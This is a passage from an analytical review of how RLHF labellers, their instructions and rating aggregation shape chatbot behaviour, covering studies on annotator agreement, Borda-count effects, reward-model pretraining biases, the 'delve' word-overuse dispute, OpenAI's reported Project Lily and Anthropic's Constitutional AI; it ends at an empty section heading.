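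To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but was given only a short definition of hate speech.

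| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question with short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

κ compares A, the average agreement between two labellers, with C, the agreement expected if people gave each label at its overall rate without looking at the posts. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the descriptive group, the published figures imply that C was about 67%, so 74% agreement was only a small improvement over chance.

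The same figures imply that the less common label made up about 20% of judgements in the descriptive and control groups and 17% in the group with guidelines. The guidelines therefore hardly changed how often people used that label, but they led people to use it for the same posts. The control group, which was given a short definition, disagreed about as much as the people who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on.

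More agreement would also make a reward model's preferences stronger. Suppose that labellers chose between two chatbot answers, agreed as often as these groups did, and split in the same proportions on every pair. About 85% of them would choose the more popular answer at 74% agreement, and about 97% would at 94% agreement. In the Bradley–Terry model, the more popular answer would lead in reward by 1.7 points at the lower rate of agreement and 3.4 at the higher. With β at 1, a model that initially gave the popular answer 10% of the time would give it 38% of the time after training on labels made under the looser instructions, and 77% after training on labels made under the detailed ones.

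The experiment used yes-or-no labels for hate speech, and chatbot answers differ in many more ways than such a label can capture. High agreement also doesn't show that the standard is good, since detailed guidelines could presumably make people apply a bad rule just as consistently. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the standard down, because outsiders can then challenge it, but they warn that whoever writes it may overlook minority views.

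InstructGPT's instructions were mostly prescriptive, but the question about which answer labellers would rather receive was descriptive. Anthropic left more to its labellers in its 2022 project. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's researchers as choosing to "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

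The meaning of the low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their labellers, about 63%, depends on the type of instructions. Under prescriptive instructions, such disagreement means that labellers misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, whereas under descriptive instructions it may be the variety that the developer wanted.

Descriptive instructions also suit standard RLHF poorly. As Röttger and colleagues point out, surveying opinions on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of people, and reducing their answers to a single label discards the range of opinion the survey was meant to capture. If a project asks one person per comparison for a personal view, its labels neither follow a consistent standard nor form a usable survey.

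An outsider would learn most from the guidelines when the instructions are prescriptive, and from a description of the labellers when the instructions are descriptive. In practice the outsider needs both, because even prescriptive guidelines have gaps that labellers fill with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but did not remove it. They recommend a diverse group of labellers even when everyone is supposed to apply the same standard.

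### Measuring the discretion that remains

Buyl and colleagues compare labellers to judges, who have to apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. They call labellers' room to decide for themselves "alignment discretion" and tried to measure it in two public datasets: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety comparisons.

They started with 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles for chatbots from users. The principles included avoiding racism and sexism, being helpful and protecting free speech. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. The researchers then sorted the pairs:

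- In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- In a conflict, some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- In a case of indifference, no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and there the labeller's choice in effect decided which principle should take priority. Labellers were also left to choose when the principles favoured neither answer. When the principles reached a consensus, it should have decided the choice, but labellers chose the other answer in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

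Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. They picked the principles after the labelling was done, so the labellers were not breaking any rule they had been given. A single principle was enough to form a consensus if GPT-4o found the other 20 irrelevant, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of them. When GPT-4o chose between the answers itself, it went against the consensus in under 1% of cases, but its own judgements had defined that consensus. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their labellers about 37% of the time, so it is not surprising that these labellers disagreed 29% of the time with a model's reading of someone else's principles.

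The results for conflicts are more informative, because they show what labellers gave priority to when nobody had told them how to weigh the principles. The researchers gave each principle a weight and fitted the weights to the labellers' choices:

P(labeller sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w_c − w_d)

Here w_c and w_d are the weights of the two principles. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with principles in place of answers. In Anthropic's data, no principle won every time, but rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had low weights, as one might expect in data collected to reduce harm.

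PKU-SafeRLHF also provides some evidence on how changing the question affects the ranking of principles. For each pair of answers, it records which one people preferred in general, which was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles under each question. The general-preference ranking ordered about 26% of pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking and about 32% differently from the safety ranking. Both differences are noticeable, but the figures are too uncertain to show which ranking was closer to general preference.

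Reward models learned the labellers' priorities fairly well. After training on Anthropic's data, reward models built on two open model families, Llama-3 and Mistral, ordered 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the labellers, respectively. The corresponding language models differed from the labellers on 71% and 44% of pairs after RLHF, slightly more than before it. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to give a language model the labellers' priorities.

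Their test does not quite show this. They asked each language model to choose between two existing answers, whereas RLHF trains a model to write answers. A model could write in a way that labellers prefer and still be a poor judge of other answers, especially if it is as small as these models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Ratings and comparisons

Instructions also determine the form of the question labellers answer. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked whether disagreement came mainly from the items, the form of the task or the choice of labellers. They took 720 conversations from Anthropic's dataset, each with two possible answers, and recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course. Two people judged each conversation.

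Each participant judged answers in two ways, at different times. In one, they rated single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared two answers, picked the better one, if any, and recorded whether it was a little or much better. The researchers left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations, so their instructions were largely descriptive.

Overall agreement was similar in both formats. Two people made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared answers directly, and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred their choices from the single ratings. These results do not support the common assumption among developers that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

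Changing the format did affect individual judgements. A person's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as it matched another person's direct choice. Labellers also disagreed strongly on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two labellers' scores were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in each format was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that disagreement depends more on the task's design than on the items.

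The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be the ordinary inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in other datasets. With only two people per item, a strong disagreement also depends heavily on which two people judged it, and that alone would keep the overlap low. Even so, a developer cannot assume that ratings and comparisons would have the same effect on a reward model.

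The study compared human labellers with language models of at most 8 billion parameters. The models mostly agreed with each other more than people did, and the items they disagreed on were rarely the ones people disagreed on, with an overlap below 0.07. Because the study did not compare different groups of people, it provides little evidence on whether a labeller's background matters more than the instructions.

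### Examples that labellers copy

Labellers may also take more from an example than its writer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets, mostly of questions that paid workers had written to test language models. For each dataset, they looked for the most common word pattern in the examples shown to the workers. On average, this pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the questions the workers then wrote. In a dataset about how long events last, "how long" appeared in every example and in 87.6% of the test questions.

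Some of this overlap would have happened anyway. In one dataset, the pattern was "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did". It appeared in only one of the seven examples but in about 40% of the questions, probably because people often phrase questions that way in English.

A small experiment gives better evidence that examples affect the questions people write. Ten graduate students wrote five questions for each of two tasks, under instructions with or without examples. In the task about the duration of events, 68% of the questions used "how long" when the instructions included examples, compared with 38% when they didn't, and the number of different patterns fell from ten to four. In the other task, which was about working out who or what a text refers to, the share of questions that asked for a name in the same way as the examples rose from 8% to 32%.

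The pattern could then affect a model trained on these questions. When Parmar and colleagues trained language models only on questions with the common pattern, a small model scored about 25% lower on questions without it, averaged over the datasets they tested. A larger version scored 8% lower. Both models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be even less sensitive to the pattern.

These workers wrote questions rather than ranking answers, so the closest parallel in RLHF is writing demonstrations. If the examples for a political topic all opened with a disclaimer, labellers might copy it into their own demonstrations, even if no rule required it. Bhatia and colleagues found that most of the change in their models' stances came from demonstrations, so a copied habit could matter. None of the studies above tested this for contested topics, but this possibility is a reason to look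 at the examples in a set of instructions as well as the rules.

### Project Lily

Outsiders sometimes learn about current instructions only through leaks. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media on 14 September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. He had seen instruction guides, internal messages, the rating system and some of the users' prompts.

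The contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies. The scale runs from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. According to one guide, an excellent reply shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style.

OpenAI wants ChatGPT's replies to be less sycophantic, with fewer emojis and less "AI-speak", and does not want ChatGPT to present itself as human. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives examples from the 404 Media report: ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

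The rule about claimed experiences is prescriptive and fairly easy to apply. "Appropriately warm" requires much more judgement, because the contractor has to decide how much sympathy a reply can show before it becomes flattery. One contractor complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so a well-written reply with a subtle error could score highly. However, Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably check facts.

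These rules mostly concern the manner of the model's answers, but they can also affect what it says on contested questions. If contractors mark down flattery, for instance, the model may become less likely to endorse whatever political opinion a user expresses. The reported passages contain no position on any political issue.

OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a filter to remove personal information before contractors see them, and conceded that the filter can miss some. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI did not answer directly when he asked whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a statement on its website that people may review content to "improve model performance". Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

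The leak is good evidence of what OpenAI asked of these contractors, but it does not show how their ratings affected ChatGPT. The leaked material does not identify which model was being trained, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the report. Without a comparison of the model before and after training, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the guides made. If ChatGPT starts using fewer emojis, Project Lily may be the reason, but OpenAI could get the same result by adding a line to the instructions it receives with every conversation.

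## How many people's ratings become one model's behaviour

Labellers may disagree about a contested question, but training combines their ratings into one reward model, which is then used to train one chatbot. Aggregation is the rule for combining their judgements. When a developer leaves aggregation to the loss function, the model can end up far from the labellers' average opinion.

### Two groups in one pool

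Suppose labellers compare two answers to a political question, x and y. Members of group A choose x 80% of the time, and those of group B choose it 10% of the time. If group A makes up 70% of the pool and everyone makes the same number of comparisons, x wins 59% of them (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1). To predict that rate, the Bradley–Terry model has to score x above y by ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36 points. With equal numbers from each group, x wins 45% of comparisons and scores 0.20 points below y.

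These gaps look small, but reinforcement learning can magnify them. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, full optimisation leads to:

odds of x over y = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of comparisons that x won, and β is the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model. With β at 1, the model gives x exactly as often as the labellers chose it. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the labellers' odds to the tenth power, so the model almost always gives the answer that a modest majority preferred.

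| Group A's share of the pool | Comparisons that x wins | Reward gap | How often the model gives x (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | −0.49 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 55% | 48.5% | −0.06 | 35% |
| 60% | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 70% | 59% | 0.36 | 97% |

The tipping point comes when group A makes up four sevenths of the pool, or about 57%. Near that point, a few hiring decisions can greatly change the model's behaviour. In a team of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, replacing two members of group B with two from group A would raise A's share from 55% to 60%, and the model would go from giving x about a third of the time to more than two thirds.

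The example assumes that the developer assigns comparisons at random and collects enough of them to measure p exactly, that the reward model fits them perfectly, and that training continues to the optimum. Training that stops early would leave the model between its starting point and the figures in the table. The same labellers can also produce different behaviour in models with different starting points. If the odds of x were 1 to 9 before reinforcement learning, the 70% pool would produce x 81% of the time instead of 97%, and the tipping point would rise to about 65%.

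### An accidental voting rule

With more than two possible answers, it is less obvious whose preference wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary preference learning gives one answer a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. In Borda voting, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places lower. A chatbot answer's Borda count is the probability that labellers prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

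The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs. Real datasets break the last assumption, because developers usually collect comparisons between answers their current models produce. The theorem is still a useful guide to how the loss function handles disagreement among raters.

Suppose a user asks for a one-sided political argument, and the chatbot can make the argument, give a balanced overview or refuse. Suppose also that 60% of labellers rank the responses in that order, while the other 40% dislike the argument and rank the overview first, refusal second and the argument last. The argument would win a majority vote against either alternative, with 60% each time. The overview beats the argument in only 40% of comparisons but always beats refusal, so its average win rate is higher, at 70% to the argument's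 60%. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would score the overview about 0.3 points higher than the argument. If β were 0.1 and the three responses started out equally likely, the chatbot would give the overview about 95% of the time.

If the developer never shows labellers any refusals, the argument leads the overview by 0.4 points, and the chatbot makes the argument about 98% of the time, although no labeller has changed their mind. The answers a developer has labellers compare can therefore determine how the chatbot responds to a contested question, even when the labellers and their instructions stay the same.

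Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts also give labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who want the argument claimed to prefer a refusal to the overview, the overview's average would fall to 40% and the argument would win. A labeller would need some idea of how others were voting to plan this, so it is a bigger worry with an organised group than with isolated freelancers.

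Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college, trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from each mention and 20% gain ten, mentioning the grant helps by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of users would still choose the response without it. A model fitted by least squares to numerical ratings of benefit would recover the average if people used the same scale.

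The underlying problem is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is information that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, labellers made some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both together has no information about which was being judged. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On Anthropic's data, wider distributions showed where the two goals conflicted. A developer can use this to see that the labels disagree, but still has to decide what the model should do about it.

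### What a single label leaves out

Very different pools of labellers could produce InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate. If labellers split in the same proportions on every comparison, the split would be about 84 to 16. The rate would also be 73% if they were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 54%. A single label would usually match the majority's view in the first pool, while more than half of the labels in the second would depend on which labeller happened to be asked.

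A developer could tell these pools apart by collecting several labels for the same comparisons, but would still not know why people disagreed. In the pool that is 70% group A, two labellers picked at random would agree about x and y 52% of the time. They would agree just as often in a pool with no groups, where everyone was unsure and chose x with a probability of 59%. The developer could detect the groups only if the records showed who gave each label. Two members of group A would agree 68% of the time and two members of group B 82%, but a member of A and a member of B would agree only 26% of the time.

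Collecting only one label per comparison can be reasonable. With a fixed budget, labelling a comparison twice means labelling one fewer new comparison, and a reward model can average over many similar prompts. But the average may be unreliable for a topic with few prompts. If the dataset had just 20 comparisons like the one between x and y, there would be about a 15% chance that most of the labels favoured y, even though the pool as a whole favours x. InstructGPT's reward-model data had only a few hundred moral prompts, so any one moral issue may have had no more than a handful.

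### Changing the raters and the rules

The arithmetic shows what could happen, and *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from trained models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as someone else, such as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. People who rated the same answer gave different scores in about 85% of cases.

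As in the datasets described earlier, groups differed in their ratings, though less than the paper's summary suggests. Men's odds of rating an answer toxic were 18% lower than women's, which the summary reports as men rating answers 18% less toxic. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Black participants' odds of rating an answer as more emotionally aware were 44% higher than White participants' odds, and conservatives' odds were 27% higher than liberals'. Germans and Americans did not differ detectably on any of the five qualities.

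The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. The groups being compared contributed equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as present or absent.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In each comparison, the better-scoring model was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more severely. The reason is unclear, because someone who marks every answer one point lower still puts the answers in the same order,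 so strictness alone should not affect an algorithm that learns from pairs of answers. The groups may have ordered the answers differently, but Ali and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

This is the most direct evidence here that changing the raters changes the model, but it has weaknesses. Only 138 participants were Black, so that contrast probably uses fewer than 700 ratings from each group. Participants saw random selections of answers, so the groups' training data could differ by chance as well as by opinion. Testing seven models does not solve this, because all seven learned from the same ratings. The paper does not report training models on two random halves of the same group, which would help show how far models differ by chance.

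The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but the study began from the finding that groups judge emotional awareness differently. So Black participants might not have agreed that the models trained on White participants' ratings were more emotionally aware.

Ali and colleagues also kept the pool fixed and changed how they processed its ratings. In each comparison in the table, the first option produced the less toxic models.

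| What changed | Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating kept or majority vote | 0.084 |
| Algorithm | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against their average. It may have done badly because of the settings the researchers chose, so the last row is weak evidence about the algorithm in general. The rating-scale result may simply reflect a difference in the amount of data, because the researchers made the two-point scale by converting the five-point ratings and discarding the neutral ones, which left less to learn from.

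Keeping every rating also provides more training data than taking a majority vote, since each answer had about three ratings. Ali and colleagues' other results help to separate the two effects. Averaging each answer's ratings gave one label per answer, as the majority vote did, but reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for the vote. Averaging therefore seems to have preserved useful information that was lost in the vote. Keeping only unanimous answers reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but raters disagreed on 85% of answers, so very few examples were left to train on.

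In this study, the method of combining ratings affected toxicity more than the choice between women's and men's ratings did. The models were small and the prompts covered a single subject, so this may not hold elsewhere. But it suggests that an accurate description of the labellers could leave out a larger influence on the model's behaviour.

### Comparing models before and after tuning

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with a different pool of labellers. They have to infer the labellers' influence from the model's behaviour, which could also have other causes.

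*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. Base models tended to answer most like people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The researchers noted that this shift was broadly in line with what OpenAI had reported about InstructGPT's labellers.

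This resemblance is suggestive, but it is a single match between one company's models and one pool of raters. Tuning also involved the developer's instructions, the demonstrations and the selection of prompts, any of which could have moved the answers in the same direction. The study design can show that a tuned model's answers are closer to those of some groups, but not that people from those groups caused the shift.

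Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had better control over the starting point in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They compared open models with the base models they came from, so it is reasonable to attribute the changes they found to tuning. Among other effects, tuning widened the gap between the models' performance on US English and their performance on Indian and Nigerian English. But some popular open models of that period were trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, so human labellers' preferences could have influenced them only indirectly.

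Checkpoints from each stage of training narrow down the possible causes further. Like *Value Drifts*, *The One-Word Census* (2026) traces most of a change to demonstrations. The change it examines is language models' tendency to converge on the same one-word answers. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common choice across models rose from 23% to 54% during supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning changed it little after that. Part of the rise occurred because base models are bad at answering questions. Still, someone who saw only the base and final versions might have attributed the convergence to the people who compared answers, even though it was already present before preference training.

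### Values inherited from pretraining

The reward model is supposed to represent the labellers, but it is usually built from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated how much of that earlier learning remains. They gave ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

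Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, had different top answers, "Freedom" and "Love". The underlying language models showed the same difference, including versions that had only been pretrained.

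To rule out differences in later training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model with identical data and settings. In a run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. In further runs with different amounts of data, the gap largely disappeared with roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained between each of them and reward models built on Qwen, another open family.

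Anthropic's 2022 dataset, with about 162,000 comparisons, would exceed the lower of these thresholds, but the threshold for a different model or subject is hard to know. The experiments covered two broad kinds of values and one-word answers, and the models the researchers trained themselves had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Larger versions of the underlying language models differed more than smaller ones did. Christian and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who found that differences between base models narrowed during RLHF but did not disappear.

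Both reward models learned from the same judgements, so the influence this design identifies cannot come from the labellers. The design does not show that labellers have little influence. In the same experiments, preference data made the two models more similar, and more data made them more similar still.

A lean that the reward model retains from pretraining can matter most when the labeller pool is nearly balanced. In the two-group example with 60% from group A, labellers' choices put x ahead by 0.08 points, and the model gives x 69% of the time. If the reward model had retained a lean of 0.2 points towards y, y would lead by 0.12 points, and the model would give x only 23% of the time. The base model would also affect the starting odds, so it can influence the outcome twice. An outsider who knew only about the labellers could therefore wrongly predict that the model would favour x.

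### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known attempt to trace a model's habits to its labellers concerns vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In 2024, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT's use of such words might come from labellers in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" was supposedly more common in everyday English.

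Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had surged in abstracts without an obvious reason and that GPT-3.5 overused. They searched for these words in a collection of texts from different varieties of English and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, rather few for studying a rare word like "delve". The result removes some support for the dialect explanation but does not refute it.

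They also tested two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT were more predictable than human ones for the version with fine-tuning and RLHF, but not for the base version. This suggests that something in post-training caused the difference, but doesn't identify the stage, and the difference may have little to do with the 21 words. In an online experiment, the researchers asked people to choose between abstracts with and without the words. They considered the results inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

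In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared a base version of Llama 3.2 with its tuned counterpart to find words that became more common after tuning. The adjective "nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, from countries in the global South where English is widely used. These participants were meant to resemble the workers technology companies often hire. They chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few.

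Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. That slight preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. At β = 0.1, training on that gap would take a model from even odds to a 72% chance of using the style with more of these words. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that training can turn a barely noticeable preference into an obvious habit.

It is less certain that the preference was real. The researchers excluded 46.8% of participants for careless or very fast responses, a rate they say is in line with similar studies. Their main test treated the remaining 4,039 choices as independent, although the same people and abstracts appeared many times. They also fitted a model that allowed for this and reported a highly significant result, but they tested whether the average preference differed from zero, when no preference would be 50%. Their figures imply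 that the result was only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in eight.

The results for "nuanced" also fit the theory poorly. When the wordier abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out as a sign of AI writing. Labellers who worked before ChatGPT made such words notorious might have reacted differently, but the experiment cannot show this.

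Even a solid preference would not have shown whether the labellers' background was responsible, because everyone in the experiment came from the global South and there was no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and offer other explanations. Labellers tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more popular. People who skim unfamiliar text may also treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they come from, in which case a developer would get much the same result from labellers in Ohio.

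Evidence from other languages makes it less likely that dialect alone is the explanation. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 overuses words for similar concepts in unrelated languages. Nigerian English could not cause this directly, although a model might learn a pattern from English feedback and repeat it in Spanish or Korean.

Most studies that separate the stages of training use open models, which may lack the habits people notice in commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted how often models writing in Mandarin used a stock "not X, but Y" construction. Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used it less than 0.5 times, including most of those trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The training that outsiders could inspect therefore largely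 lacked whatever produced the habit in the commercial models.

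## Published rules and AI feedback as substitutes for knowing the labellers

Two developments since InstructGPT may have made labellers less important. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and language models can do much of the rating that developers used to pay people to do. If a model rates answers by public rules, an outsider could perhaps read the rules and not worry about whom the developer hired.

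This argument works best for the original version of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback, because its written principles were the rater's actual instructions.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot without any human labels for harm. They started with a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful, and it would also help with harmful requests.

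1. **Critique.** The researchers gave this model a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They then told it to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its own answer.
2. **Revision.** They told the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the wifi example, the new answer advised against the hacking. They collected four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, drawing a principle at random from a list of 16 each time.
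3. **Fine-tuning.** They trained a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. **AI comparison.** The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, chose between them under one principle, again drawn at random. One principle told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
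5. **Preference model.** The researchers trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on these choices together with human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then worked as in RLHF.

Bai and colleagues argue that training on AI feedback guided by written principles is more transparent than ordinary RLHF. Nobody could summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, even if a developer published them, whereas anyone can read 16 principles. Bai and colleagues also published the worked examples they showed the feedback model, so a reader in 2022 had nearly all of its instructions.

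However, those instructions left a lot to the rater's judgment. A wise and friendly person might hold almost any view on immigration, so the feedback model's choice on that subject would depend mostly on its training. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the leanings of the language models they are built from, and a feedback model may well do the same.

The random draw also worked as a voting rule. Suppose that six of the 16 principles favour answer x to a prompt, four favour answer y, and the feedback model is equally likely to choose either under the other six. Over many draws, x would win about 56% of comparisons. If the researchers reworded two of the neutral principles to favour y, the answers would tie. Many of the real principles were quite similar, so a concern that appeared in several of them counted several times. As Buyl and colleagues point out, drawing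 principles at random leaves open which should take priority when they conflict.

Technical settings that nobody could have learned from the principles also mattered. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and training on those labels produced a chatbot with more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the model's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4 points, compared with 4.6 points for a 99% label.

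### What people still did

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of its data. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest. The researchers wrote the worked examples by hand and chose the principles in a way they call "fairly ad hoc". They thought a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop the principles in future.

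Human ratings could also influence the harmlessness labels indirectly. The basic feedback model had only been pretrained, but for step-by-step reasoning the researchers used the helpful model, which had been trained on human ratings. To test whether models could judge harm, they used 438 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked, so a high score meant that a model's judgments matched their rankings.

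Paid workers judged the finished chatbots, but a change in their instructions makes the result harder to interpret. In Anthropic's earlier project, labellers picked the more harmless answer, which probably taught the model to dodge sensitive questions. For the new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. They also switched from MTurk and Upwork to Surge AI. The workers rated the new chatbot as more harmless than the one trained on human labels for harm, but those labels had been collected under the old instructions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the change probably lowered the older chatbot's score. Some of the apparent advantage of AI feedback may therefore come from better instructions.

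*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites further evidence that AI can replace human raters. In work by Lee and colleagues (2023), an off-the-shelf model's labels did about as well as human ones for summaries and dialogue. A developer that uses AI labels spends less on labelling but relies more on its own principles or on the labelling model's training data.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. This is plausible for AI feedback, because a consistent rater will repeat any flaw in the principles it follows, but too generous to human feedback, because labellers can also share a bias.

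### How the current documents enter training

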